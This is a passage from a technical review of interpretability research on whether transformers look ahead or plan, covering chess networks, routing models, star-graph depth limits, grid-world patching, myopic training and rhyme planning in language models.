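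The experiment shows that one change to the activations can direct many moves, but it does not show that the change replaces a subgoal the model had already stored. Kobayashi and colleagues used subgoal labels to train each matrix to produce the desired behaviour, so the matrix may have supplied the subgoal. The matrices also worked best in the middle of the network, while the probes remained accurate up to the last layer. A more direct test would copy activations from a run where the agent is heading for one subgoal into a run where it is heading for another, without training anything to produce the switch.

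Another result does suggest that the model had learned something about subgoals by itself. The researchers trained a second network to find useful control matrices without subgoal labels. It learned to switch matrices when the agent moved on to a new subgoal, but only if the transformer was already trained and its weights stayed fixed. When the two networks trained together, the second usually switched just once, at the start. The transformer's activations therefore seem to contain a structure that matches the subgoals, but it tracks the one the agent is currently pursuing. In these steering experiments, the researchers chose the order of the subgoals, so the model did not have to break a final goal into steps.

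## What the same questions find in larger models

Researchers have also used probes and patches on larger networks. Some were trained on a single task, such as chess, that is far harder than finding a path through 16 nodes. Others are pretrained language models, which are given planning problems only in a prompt or during brief fine-tuning.

### Future moves in a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with an explicit search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. It picks a move in a single forward pass, but still reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. It has one sequence position for each of the 64 squares and no causal mask. Its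 training data came from searches that used an earlier model, so it learned to predict what a search would recommend.

Jenner and colleagues wanted chess positions in which rules of thumb would probably fail. They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles that have a single winning first move, and kept the roughly 22,500 that the full Leela network solved but a smaller, weaker version did not. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White then checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The researchers count each player's turn as one move, so the rook move is the third.

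If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should affect its choice of the knight move. For each puzzle, the researchers made a corrupted board by changing a single square or the position of one piece. They selected changes that strongly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. Then they ran the network on the original board and overwrote the activation at one square, in one layer, with the one from the corrupted board.

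In layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to take a probability of 50% down to 13%. Patching the most damaging other square in each puzzle, excluding the changed square and the first move's destination, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average.

One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry information back from the third move to the first. In the example, this head would let g6 attend to h4. Setting that one attention weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles. A drop of 1.5 would reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero together had a much smaller effect.

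Other heads attend along the lines on which a particular piece can move. In puzzles that continue beyond the third move, the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from reading the third move's destination. This lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of those puzzles, while the same change to heads for other pieces had little effect. The network therefore seems to compute where the piece could move from that destination.

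A probe given the first move's destination predicted the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network.

This is much better evidence of look-ahead than the Blocksworld probes of Men and colleagues, because the researchers disrupted information about a later move and measured the effect on the present one. However, the activation at h4 could also record facts other than a planned rook move, such as that the square is empty or in line with the black king, and a network could use these facts to favour the knight move. The results for particular pieces make this explanation less likely but don't rule it out. A more direct test would replace one planned third move with another and check whether the network then chose the matching first move.

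The puzzles are also an unusual sample. In 83% of them, the opponent's reply lands on the square the first piece has just moved to, usually to capture it, compared with 47% of the original puzzles. The effects were weaker when the reply landed on a different square. Jenner and colleagues therefore claim only that the network looks ahead in some positions. They followed a single line of play in each puzzle and did not test whether the network compares several lines.

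*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) took up both questions and sorted the puzzles by which moves share a destination square. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move went to a different square. When all three moves went to different squares, patching any single head had little effect.

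Cruz also found effects from the fifth move, though they ranged from strong to barely visible depending on the type of puzzle. The seventh move seems to lie near the network's limit, since probes predicted its destination only slightly better than probes on an untrained network did. Probes could also find the opponent's moves, but patching their squares had no significant direct effect unless one of the player's own moves shared the square.

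In 609 other puzzles with two alternative lines of play, corrupting the squares that matter to one line often made the network choose the other. This is close to the more direct test, because the change has a predictable result and doesn't just lower accuracy. The result supports the view that the network represents more than one line, but it doesn't show how the network compares them.

A network may also look ahead without the result determining its move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats the experiments of Jenner and colleagues on "forgotten" puzzles to test whether look-ahead breaks down there or works normally but is overridden. According to the paper's subtitle, learned priors override look-ahead. If so, a wrong move doesn't prove that a network failed to look ahead.

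### Planned routes and fixed sweeps

Askari and colleagues studied routing networks that also learned a single task, finding a short tour that visits every point and returns to the start. Of the three networks they compare, AM and POMO do most of their processing before the tour begins, then use a single layer to choose each point. LEHD runs one layer before the tour and six layers for each choice.

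The researchers used probes to predict the point each network would itself visit several steps later. This avoids a weakness of the Blocksworld probes, whose target was the correct plan. For LEHD, accuracy was about 80% two steps ahead and faded beyond four or five steps. The researchers also tested the probes on cases where LEHD does not go to the nearest point, to check that the probes were not just predicting that point.

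For AM and POMO, accuracy fell sharply beyond the next step. Both networks mostly follow a fixed pattern. AM moves anticlockwise around the starting point and POMO moves clockwise, and both go back and forth between the outer and inner points. A network can complete a tour this way without storing a sequence of later moves. The pattern works fairly well on evenly scattered points, like those in the training data, but badly on clustered ones.

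In the steering experiment described earlier, strengthening the later points on an alternative route moved LEHD towards the first point of that route. LEHD also has a more general sense of direction. The researchers replaced its representation of the starting point, to which the tour must return, with that of another point it had already visited. They then compared the order of the remaining points before and after the change, on a scale from 0 to 1:

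| Angle between the real and substituted starting points, seen from the current point | LEHD: similarity to the original order | LEHD: similarity to the reverse order | POMO: similarity to the original order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0°–30° | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.96 |
| 90°–120° | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| 150°–180° | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.96 |

When the substituted point lay in nearly the opposite direction, LEHD tended to visit the remaining points in reverse. It therefore uses the tour's required endpoint to set the tour's direction. Like the goal compass in the taxi model, this direction affects many later moves but needn't specify any of them.

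The extra layers at each step may explain why LEHD looks ahead and AM and POMO don't. But LEHD also learned from solved examples, while the other two learned by trial and error, so the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

### The depth ceiling on star graphs

Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) returned to star graphs in *The Depth Ceiling* to measure how far language models can look ahead without writing out intermediate steps. The model must answer with only the first node on the path to the goal. Every chain has the same length m, which is also the look-ahead depth. Working backwards from the goal takes m − 1 lookups, so they left out m = 2, where the answer is the goal's neighbour.

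Each model trained on star graphs with one fixed depth and one fixed number of chains, with only the correct answer to learn from. It had none of the shallower problems that made the task learnable for Frydenlund's networks and those of Saparov and colleagues.

Guessing succeeds more often when there are fewer chains, so Xu and colleagues convert accuracy into a score they call skill:

Skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

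where k is the number of chains. Guessing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 1. An accuracy of 70% gives a skill of 0.40 with two chains and 0.67 with ten. They count a model as capable at depth m if it beats guessing for at least one of five values of k (2, 3, 4, 5 and 10), by a margin that a guesser would reach no more than once in 100,000 tries.

The deepest stars on which each model passed were:

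| Model | Preparation for each type of star | Greatest depth |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer (1.6 million parameters) | 100,000 training graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 3 |
| Qwen 3-8B | Fine-tuned on 10,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 2.5-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 4 |
| Qwen 3-32B | Fine-tuned on 2,000 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-4o | Fine-tuned on 100 graphs | 5 |
| GPT-5.4 | Prompt without examples | 5 |
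| GPT-5.4 | Prompt with three solved examples | 7 |

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Xu and colleagues turned off its written reasoning, and they could not fine-tune it because OpenAI doesn't let the public do so.

The small transformer's success at depth 3 qualifies the star-graph failure that Bachmann and Nagarajan reported. Xu and colleagues attribute that failure to the lack of shallow stars in the earlier study. At depth 4, the small transformer learned to name a neighbour of the centre but not to choose the right one. It then memorised the training graphs. Giving it 16 or 32 layers, more heads or wider vectors did not help.

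Larger models handled many chains much better than long ones. Qwen 2.5-7B solved stars with ten chains of length 3, which the small transformer could not do, but both failed at depth 4.

These ceilings are less exact than they appear in the table. Fine-tuned GPT-4o solved depth 5 with two, three, five and ten chains but scored no better than guessing with four. Qwen 3-32B solved it only with four and five chains. More chains don't consistently make the problem harder, so the results probably depend partly on luck in training, and further runs might succeed at greater depths. The amount of training data also differed greatly between models.

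The strict threshold matters most for GPT-5.4 and GPT-4o, because the researchers tested each on only 100 graphs of each type. At depth 6 without examples, GPT-5.4 gave about 25 correct answers on 100 stars with ten chains. Random guessing would give about 10, and the threshold was 26. GPT-5.4's skill was also positive for every other number of chains, so it probably had some ability at depth 6, even though its limit in the table is 5.

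### Learning a method and carrying it out

Xu and colleagues took the version of each model fine-tuned on the hardest type of star it had solved and tested it on depths from 3 to 10. Each was nearly perfect at every depth up to the one it had trained on, so it had not simply learned to take a fixed number of steps. All but Qwen 2.5-7B also beat guessing at least one step beyond that depth.

Qwen 3-32B, trained at depth 5, remained above chance up to depth 8. The abstract gives 8 as the overall limit, but the main text reports that GPT-4o remained above chance four steps beyond its training depth, which would put the limit at 9. Models trained directly on depth 6 never did better than guessing. Models of the same size could carry out a method at that depth after learning it on easier star graphs, so the models trained directly on depth 6 failed because training did not find a method.

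The models' mistakes suggest how they find a path. When Qwen 2.5-7B was wrong on deeper stars, 95% of its answers were nodes farther along the correct chain. A model that starts at the goal and runs out of steps before it reaches the centre would make this mistake. A model that searches outwards and picks the wrong chain would more often answer with one of the centre's other neighbours. Errors farther along the correct chain were less common in the more capable models. Xu and colleagues suggest that those models may learn several strategies at once.

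All these results are behavioural. The only internal evidence comes from the small transformer. The researchers measured what share of its attention to the edges went to the correct chain at the last token of the prompt. In the networks that failed, this share was close to 1/k, as it would be if the network ignored the goal. In the networks that succeeded with three or more chains, the share was substantially higher. Early layers attended to the goal, and later layers attended to edges closer and closer to the centre.

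This looks like the climb that Brinkmann and colleagues found in their tree network. But Xu and colleagues did not patch or ablate anything, so they can't show that the answer depends on the pattern. They also measured only the last token, which would miss any partial paths at other positions. With two chains, the share stayed near one half even when the network succeeded. Xu and colleagues suggest that the network may then follow one chain and pick the other if the first doesn't lead to the goal. There is no internal evidence for the language models, so we don't know whether GPT-4o or GPT-5.4 works backwards.

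The limit disappeared when the researchers trained the models to write out the nodes from the goal back to the answer. After about 20 training updates, the fine-tuned language models solved stars of depth 20 almost perfectly.

They also trained the small transformer to write the steps and then removed them one at a time. With two chains, it could eventually solve depth 6 without writing any steps, twice the depth it had reached when trained on answers alone. It failed at depth 7, and with more chains it did not get past depth 3.

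Xu and colleagues see the ceiling as support for monitoring a model's chain of thought, because a model that can't plan silently has to write its plan where people can read it. The experiments support this argument only for methods that a model must discover from final answers alone. Gradually removing the written steps let the small transformer reach greater depths, and training on a mixture of depths let Saparov and colleagues' networks go deeper still.

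### Patching a language model in a grid world

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) intervened on GPT-OSS-20B, a pretrained language model from OpenAI with public weights. The model received a complete grid as text, with one token per cell, and moved towards a goal one cell at a time. It could reason in writing before each move.

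The researchers first trained probes to predict the next ten moves from activations just before and just after this reasoning. The probes had to predict all ten at once, so they couldn't base later predictions on earlier ones. The best probe predicted the next move correctly 41.5% of the time before the reasoning and 66.5% after it. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five moves correctly in 7.3% of cases, compared with 0.1% for random choices among the four directions.

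Random choice is a low baseline, because paths often continue in the same direction for several cells. A probe that found only the rough direction of the goal would also beat it.

Arghal and colleagues ran the patching experiment on pairs of 7×7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. No move was optimal in both grids of a pair, and the model chose correctly in each before patching. They copied activations from one grid's run into the other's at four places: all the grid tokens, only the changed cells, the tokens just before the reasoning, and those just after it.

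Copying a single layer (7, 15 or 23) never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all layers at once always changed it, according to the appendix, although the main text reports this only for the grid tokens and the token just before the answer. In a control where the move should have stayed the same, it did in all 144 cases, so copying had not simply disrupted the model. Arghal and colleagues conclude that no single layer they tested controls the choice and that the relevant information is probably spread across layers.

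Like other very broad patches, the all-layer patch would work whatever mechanism the model used, so its success is little evidence of whether the model plans. At the grid tokens, the patch nearly replaces the whole input, and at the token just before the answer, it transfers a choice the model has already made.

The failure of the single-layer patches doesn't show that the model lacks a plan either. During each patch, other layers still held information from the original grid. The researchers tested only three layers and recorded only whether the chosen move changed. After written reasoning, the model's probability for its chosen move is close to 1, so a patch could shift the scores considerably without changing the choice. Measuring the logit difference would have revealed these partial effects.

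Even a successful single-layer patch would have shown only that the model uses the agent's or the goal's position. To test for look-ahead, the researchers would have to leave both positions unchanged and change a planned later move.

The best-known causal evidence of look-ahead in ordinary text comes from rhyme. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a production model from Anthropic, represents a possible rhyme word for the end of a line before it begins writing that line. When they suppressed that word or substituted another, the model often wrote a different line that led naturally to a new ending.

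### Mazes and Blocksworld with written reasoning

Even with written reasoning, only 66.6% of GPT-OSS-20B's moves were optimal on the densest grids, which are mazes without loops. On open grids, all its moves were optimal. These figures are averages over grids from 7×7 to 15×15, with the model set to low reasoning effort. At higher settings, it sometimes failed to finish reasoning within 10,000 tokens.

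When the researchers hid parts of the grid until the agent came near them, a stronger model, GPT-5.1-Thinking, also retraced its steps needlessly and headed for dead ends it had already seen.

Much smaller networks can solve mazes well without writing out their reasoning first. The models of Spies and colleagues solved about 95% of new mazes, although they had trained only on mazes and their mazes came in a different format. So if a general model does poorly, that doesn't show that mazes are too hard for a transformer without written reasoning.

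In another grid, GPT-OSS-20B had to fetch a key to open a door on the way to the goal, and it succeeded every time. The model could have written down the subgoal of fetching the key before moving, so this success is not evidence that its activations represented the subgoal. When the key served no purpose, the model still picked it up in 17% of attempts.

Emami and colleagues' Gemma-2-9B models wrote Blocksworld plans without separate reasoning, and their success rate fell sharply on problems larger than those they were trained on. Xu and colleagues avoided Blocksworld because simple rules of thumb can score fairly well on it. A model may therefore solve Blocksworld problems without looking as far ahead as its score suggests.

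Success with written reasoning doesn't show how much a model can do within one forward pass. A model that writes out the path backward from the goal needs only one lookup per node, so it could solve a star of depth 20 even if it could never look up two edges in a row within one pass. Written reasoning on a maze can work the same way, with the text recording the cells already searched and the branches still to try.

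The same written answer could also come from a model whose activations already contained the route before it began to write. To distinguish the two possibilities, researchers can ask for the first move at a fork with written reasoning turned off, as Xu and colleagues did on star graphs, and vary the depth. Success would show that the model can solve the problem in one pass. Researchers would still need to intervene on the activations to show that it does so by working out later steps.

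## The argument from small models to pretrained ones

The tree network and a large pretrained language model are both transformers, and both learned by predicting the next token. It is therefore tempting to infer that if a small transformer learned backward chaining, a pretrained model probably uses it too. This inference depends on four premises:

1. The transformer architecture favours the mechanism, so networks of very different sizes tend to arrive at it.
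2. Pretraining rewards look-ahead, as training on trees does.
3. A general model can spare the layers that the mechanism needs.
4. Researchers could recognise the mechanism if a large model had it.

The conclusion is likely only if premises 1 to 3 all hold. If each had an independent 70% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be only about one in three. Premise 4 determines whether anyone can check the conclusion and how much a failed search for the mechanism would count against it.

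### The precedent of induction heads

The best support for premise 1 is that researchers found the same mechanism, induction heads, first in toy transformers with two layers and no MLPs and then in much larger models. Induction heads complete the pattern "A B … A" with B. One head copies each token to the next position. A head in a later layer then attends to a position that holds a copy of the current token, and retrieves that position's own token.

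*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) follows 34 transformers through training and reports more than 50,000 attention-head ablations. Because MLPs make the weights of larger models hard to interpret, the paper defines induction heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. When a token recurs, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's score in the model's next-token prediction.

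Such heads formed early in training in models of every size with more than one layer. At the same time, the models became much better at in-context learning, which Olsson and colleagues measured by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. When they changed the architecture to shift when the heads could form, the timing of the improvement shifted too.

Deduction heads also depend on an earlier head that copies a token to the next position. Brinkmann and colleagues note that researchers have found similar heads in pretrained language models, so a pretrained model may already have one of the two parts that backward chaining needs.

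However, induction heads are useful in almost any text, because text repeats itself, and far fewer texts require finding the parent of a node in a shuffled edge list. The evidence about induction heads is also weaker for large models than for small ones, where ablations showed that these heads cause most in-context learning. For large models, Olsson and colleagues had mainly correlations and the argument that, since many measurements change smoothly with size, the simplest explanation is that the mechanism stays the same.

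Later ablations cast doubt on that explanation. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs represent the task that the examples in a prompt demonstrate. They studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters on tasks with ten worked examples per prompt. Because some heads score high as both types, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function-vector heads, and then did the reverse.

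In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads in this way did about as much harm as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads did far more. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally. Induction heads exist at every size, but their importance for learning from examples varies with model size. In most of the larger models, they still matter more than function-vector heads for the loss-based measure, so part of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "in-context learning". Induction heads may also help indirectly, since many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training.

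According to *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026), models that gain layers during training, or run the same layers repeatedly, rely more on induction heads than an ordinary model does, but function-vector heads still matter more than induction heads for learning from examples.

The precedent shows that a circuit from a toy model can recur in a large one. It also shows that finding deduction heads in a pretrained model would not by itself establish that the model plans with them. But it is a single, well-known success, and without a count of the toy mechanisms that researchers looked for in large models and did not find, we can infer little from it about how often such transfers succeed.

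The best objection to premise 1 comes from the small networks. Transformers of similar design learned to search, to use a rule based on degree, or to guess, depending on their training data, so the architecture doesn't always produce the same mechanism. It might still favour a general style of computation. Brinkmann and colleagues suggest that transformers may tend towards highly parallel strategies, and path merging and the register tokens fit that description equally well. But this supports only the weaker conclusion that pretrained models process several parts of a problem at once, not that they work backwards from a goal.

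### What next-token prediction rewards

Training a network to find paths through trees penalizes every wrong branch it chooses. Ordinary text contains few explicit path-finding problems, so any reward for look-ahead must come mostly from other kinds of prediction.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, distinguish two reasons why a model's current activations may help with later tokens. In pre-caching, the model computes something to help with later tokens even though it is useless for the next one. With breadcrumbs, the model computes only what helps with the next token, and this happens to help with later tokens too.

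Training can produce pre-caching because later positions attend to earlier ones. If θ_i stands for the weights as the model uses them at position i, and ℓ_j for the loss at position j, the gradient is

∇ℓ = Σ_i Σ_(j≥i) ∇_(θ_i) ℓ_j

The terms with j = i reward computation that helps with the immediate prediction, and those with j > i reward computation that helps with later ones. Wu and colleagues removed the j > i terms, a method they call myopic training, and measured how much the loss rose. A large rise means pre-caching matters.

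The first experiment used a task that requires look-ahead. Each position receives a random number x. The network must usually output x, but sometimes must output the sum of sin(10x) over the ten preceding positions. Computing each sine as its number arrives doesn't help with the current output, but it avoids computing ten sines at once later. Two-layer transformers learned to do this even when only 1% of positions required the sum, so that any given sine had about a 90% chance of never being needed. When 30% of positions required it, the scaled loss was 0.003 after ordinary training and 1.03 after myopic training. Always outputting zero would give a loss of 1.26.

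On ordinary text, myopic training performed only slightly worse than ordinary training. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, compared with 5.33 for a version that could not use earlier tokens. The myopic model therefore kept about 94% of the benefit of context, which suggests that models of this size rely mostly on breadcrumbs, features computed to predict the next token that also help with later ones. In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, the difference between ordinary and myopic training grew with scale. For those tests, the researchers continued training existing models, so the difference may partly reflect how hard it is to retrain a model that has already learned to pre-cache.

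Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained tiny transformers on children's stories and got a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That difference is about six times as large as the one in GPT-2, which doesn't fit a simple rule that pre-caching grows with model size.

The two teams used different data and models, and they blocked the training signal in different ways. In the GPT-2 experiment, later losses could still adjust the weights that attention uses to read earlier positions. Rofin and colleagues describe blocking the signal before it reaches those weights, which may handicap their myopic models more. Both teams trained on stretches of only 64 tokens, so we can't conclude much from either result about planning across a long text.

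Rofin and colleagues also tested a task that requires something like an induction head. Myopically trained networks could not learn it, because their training did not reward the first layer for copying tokens to the next position. Backward chaining probably needs pre-caching too, since joining the two ends of an edge is the same kind of preparation.

Pre-caching, however, is different from look-ahead. A network that joins the edges in advance prepares for a later prediction without using a later step to choose the present one. Conversely, the climb at the last position of the tree prompt concerns later steps but helps with the immediate prediction, so even the terms with j = i reward it. The rise in loss after myopic training therefore can't measure how much a model looks ahead.

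Using Gemma 2 2B, a pretrained model, Rofin and colleagues trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places ahead. Features that mostly affect the model's immediate prediction contributed more to these maps than features that mostly affect later predictions, which the researchers consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Like other probe results, though, this doesn't show that the model uses the information to choose its next token.

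There is causal evidence that pretrained models look ahead by one word. Hanna and Ameisen tested how Qwen-3 models choose between "a" and "an" in sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the planned noun is "accountant". The model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the two smallest always chose "a". When the researchers set the features for the planned noun to zero, "an" became less likely. Multiplying those features by five made "an" much more likely in cases that a model had got wrong. The effect was much weaker when they froze all the others, so the noun's features act at least partly through other features.

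The same models planned less in rhyming couplets. Replacing the rhyme features at the end of the first line made the larger models end the second line with the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words they wrote before the new rhyme fit it no better than the original words did.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that teacher forcing weakens the incentive to plan. If a model doesn't plan ahead during pretraining and so fails to predict "an", the training text supplies "an" anyway, and the model can still learn to predict "accountant" after it. A model that learns from its own output, as in some forms of reinforcement learning, must continue from its own bad choices. Later training may therefore reward look-ahead more than pretraining does.

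*What's the plan?* reports that adding a vector at the end of the first line changes both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, and calls implicit planning a universal mechanism. But Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at that position. The two findings may be compatible, because adding a vector shows that a model *can* respond to a rhyme supplied there, while patching tests whether the model's own activations at that position normally determine the rhyme.

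The evidence for planning is weaker at the scale of paragraphs. In *Parascopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) copied activations from the break between two paragraphs into a nearly blank prompt and let the model continue. In Gemma-2-9B, the average similarity between the continuation and the next paragraph was 0.12 when the activations came from just before the break and 0.48 when they came from the break itself. The model seems to prepare a paragraph's topic mostly when it is about to write that paragraph. The original prompts had already named both topics, so even the information found at the break needn't reflect a plan.

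Premise 2 is therefore partly true. Pretraining rewards some look-ahead when the next word depends on a specific later word, but none of these results shows that it rewards tracing a chain of five or more dependent steps.

### Competition for layers

The tree network has only one task and one attention head per layer. It can use almost all its layers to climb, and each layer that did something else could shorten the climb by an edge. A general model must learn many tasks, most of which matter more often than path-finding. The objection to premise 3 is that these tasks would take up the layers that a deep climb needs.

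Extra heads solve part of this problem. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers with 32 heads each. A climb of five edges needs one head in each of five layers, or five heads out of 1,024. That leaves 31 heads in each of those layers free for other work. Tasks would still share the MLPs and the limited space in the residual stream. The model would also need some layers to work out the connections from the text and others to turn the result into a word, so it could not use all 32 for climbing.

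The layers of an ordinary transformer have separate weights, which also makes the method harder to learn, because training must produce a new deduction head for each step of the climb. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, could learn one head and reuse it. Saparov and colleagues mention looped transformers as a design that might make search easier to learn.

Wu and colleagues measured a related competition, between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones. They gave a second model the activations of an ordinary GPT-2 model at earlier positions and trained it only to predict the next token. Its loss was 3.26, compared with 3.28 for the ordinary model, so preparing for later tokens barely worsened the ordinary model's next-token predictions. But the ordinary model did little pre-caching, so the result doesn't show how much a deep search would worsen them.

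The closest evidence on competition between tasks comes from Hanna and Ameisen, who found different mechanisms for choosing "a" or "an" and for writing couplets. They suggest that a model may learn to plan for "a" or "an" but not for couplets because the former reduces its loss more and the model is too small to learn both. A model would then have separate planning abilities for particular tasks instead of one general planner. They did not test this explanation by changing the mixture of training tasks.

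No published experiment appears to have trained a transformer on path-finding mixed with other tasks and then examined how it divides its layers among them. Researchers could mix tree problems with ordinary text in the same notation, so that the network couldn't identify the task from punctuation alone. They could then vary the share of tree problems and the number of heads per layer, and measure the deepest fork the network solves. If making tree problems rarer reduced that depth in networks with one head per layer but not in those with eight, the tasks would be competing for heads rather than layers.

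Such an experiment could also show whether the network starts backward chaining on every prompt and suppresses the result if it is irrelevant, or identifies the task first. If it starts on every prompt, researchers should look for backward chaining in the early layers of a large model. If it identifies the task first, they should look in somewhat later layers.

### Recognising the mechanism in a large model

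The small networks were easy to study partly because of how they were designed. The graph network of Saparov and colleagues has one head per layer and one-hot embeddings, which give every label and every position its own coordinate in the input vector. The researchers could therefore remove a token's position without changing its label. In a pretrained model, many features share the same coordinates. If the model uses rotary encoding, the input vector doesn't contain the position, so it can't be removed this way.

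Their reconstruction method is also expensive. It needs

L n² m F

forward passes, where L is the number of layers, n the number of tokens in the input, m the number of inputs, and F the number of features that the researchers alter. For the graph network, L n² is the number of attention weights per input, about 98,000. Altering every label and all 128 positions in an input with 41 vertices makes F equal to 41 + 128 = 169. By this formula, one input takes about 17 million forward passes, and 2,000 inputs take about 33 billion. This is feasible only because the network is tiny.

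In Llama-2-7B, the method would have to treat each of the 1,024 heads separately. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has about a billion attention weights, or half that with a causal mask. Altering just the 1,000 positions for each weight would take 500 billion to a trillion forward passes for a single prompt, each through seven billion parameters.

Researchers can find candidate heads without reconstructing the whole computation, as work on induction heads shows. Yin and Steinhardt score each head by giving the model 50 random tokens followed by the same 50 tokens, then averaging the attention from each repeated token to the token that came after its first occurrence. A similar test for deduction heads could use a random edge list followed by a node B. It would measure how strongly a head attends from B to the edge A→B, and whether the head raises the logit of A. The test would take one forward pass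 per prompt.

High-scoring heads would still need causal tests, and those that also act as induction heads would need separate ablations. Low scores would not rule out backward chaining, because a large model might divide one lookup among several heads.

Hanna and Ameisen use transcoders, which replace each MLP with a network whose output comes from a small number of readable features. This worked in models with up to 14 billion parameters, but there are few transcoders for larger models. The method also takes the attention patterns as given, so it can trace what a head copied but not why the head attended to that position. In backward chaining, each lookup determines where the next head attends, so the method would leave out the step that makes backward chaining a search.

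*Internal Planning in Language Models* measures planning without looking for a particular circuit. It applies one method to artificial grammars, path-finding and natural text, and finds that how far ahead a model plans depends on the task. This is also a reason for caution about premise 2, since a model that plans far ahead on graphs may not do so in prose.

### What the researchers claim about transfer

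Brinkmann and colleagues expect the motifs they found to help explain larger models, but say their results don't support the claim that transformers have general reasoning abilities. They point out that some image models store global information in uninformative parts of an image, and that language models can do better when researchers add uninformative tokens to the prompt. Both observations fit the idea of register tokens, but neither is evidence of backward chaining.

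Saparov and colleagues doubt that scale alone will produce robust search. When they retrained small transformers on problems written as sentences, such as "If Alex is a wumpus, then Alex is a vumpus", learning again became harder as the graphs grew, so the difficulty is not limited to bare lists of numbers. Still, they suggest that transformers may use some form of path merging in general reasoning, in which the representation of each fact stores which other facts follow from it.

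The two teams' conclusions can both be true. A large model could use the same motifs as a small one on shallow problems and still fail to learn a search that works on large graphs. Language models reached only limited depths on star graphs, which is consistent with this possibility but doesn't show which mechanism they used.

The tree experiment proves that a transformer can learn backward chaining from examples of paths. This result doesn't depend on any of the four premises.

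The work on small models also suggests a hypothesis about pretrained ones, which researchers could check with the test proposed earlier for the tree network. They would ask a pretrained model for the first move with written reasoning turned off, and replace its representation of a node on the way to the goal. If the replacements demonstrably change the represented node but the model's choice never changes to match, the model is probably not using that node to choose its move, which would count against the hypothesis.

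That a particular model will probably pass this test is a stronger claim. It requires evidence that the first three premises hold for that model, or a record of how often mechanisms from small transformers have turned up in large ones. The record is good for heads that copy a token to the next position, which researchers have already found in pretrained models, but there is no such record yet for deduction heads working in successive layers. The chess network is the nearest case, but it was trained only on chess, so it is evidence of what large transformers can learn, not of what pretraining on text teaches them.
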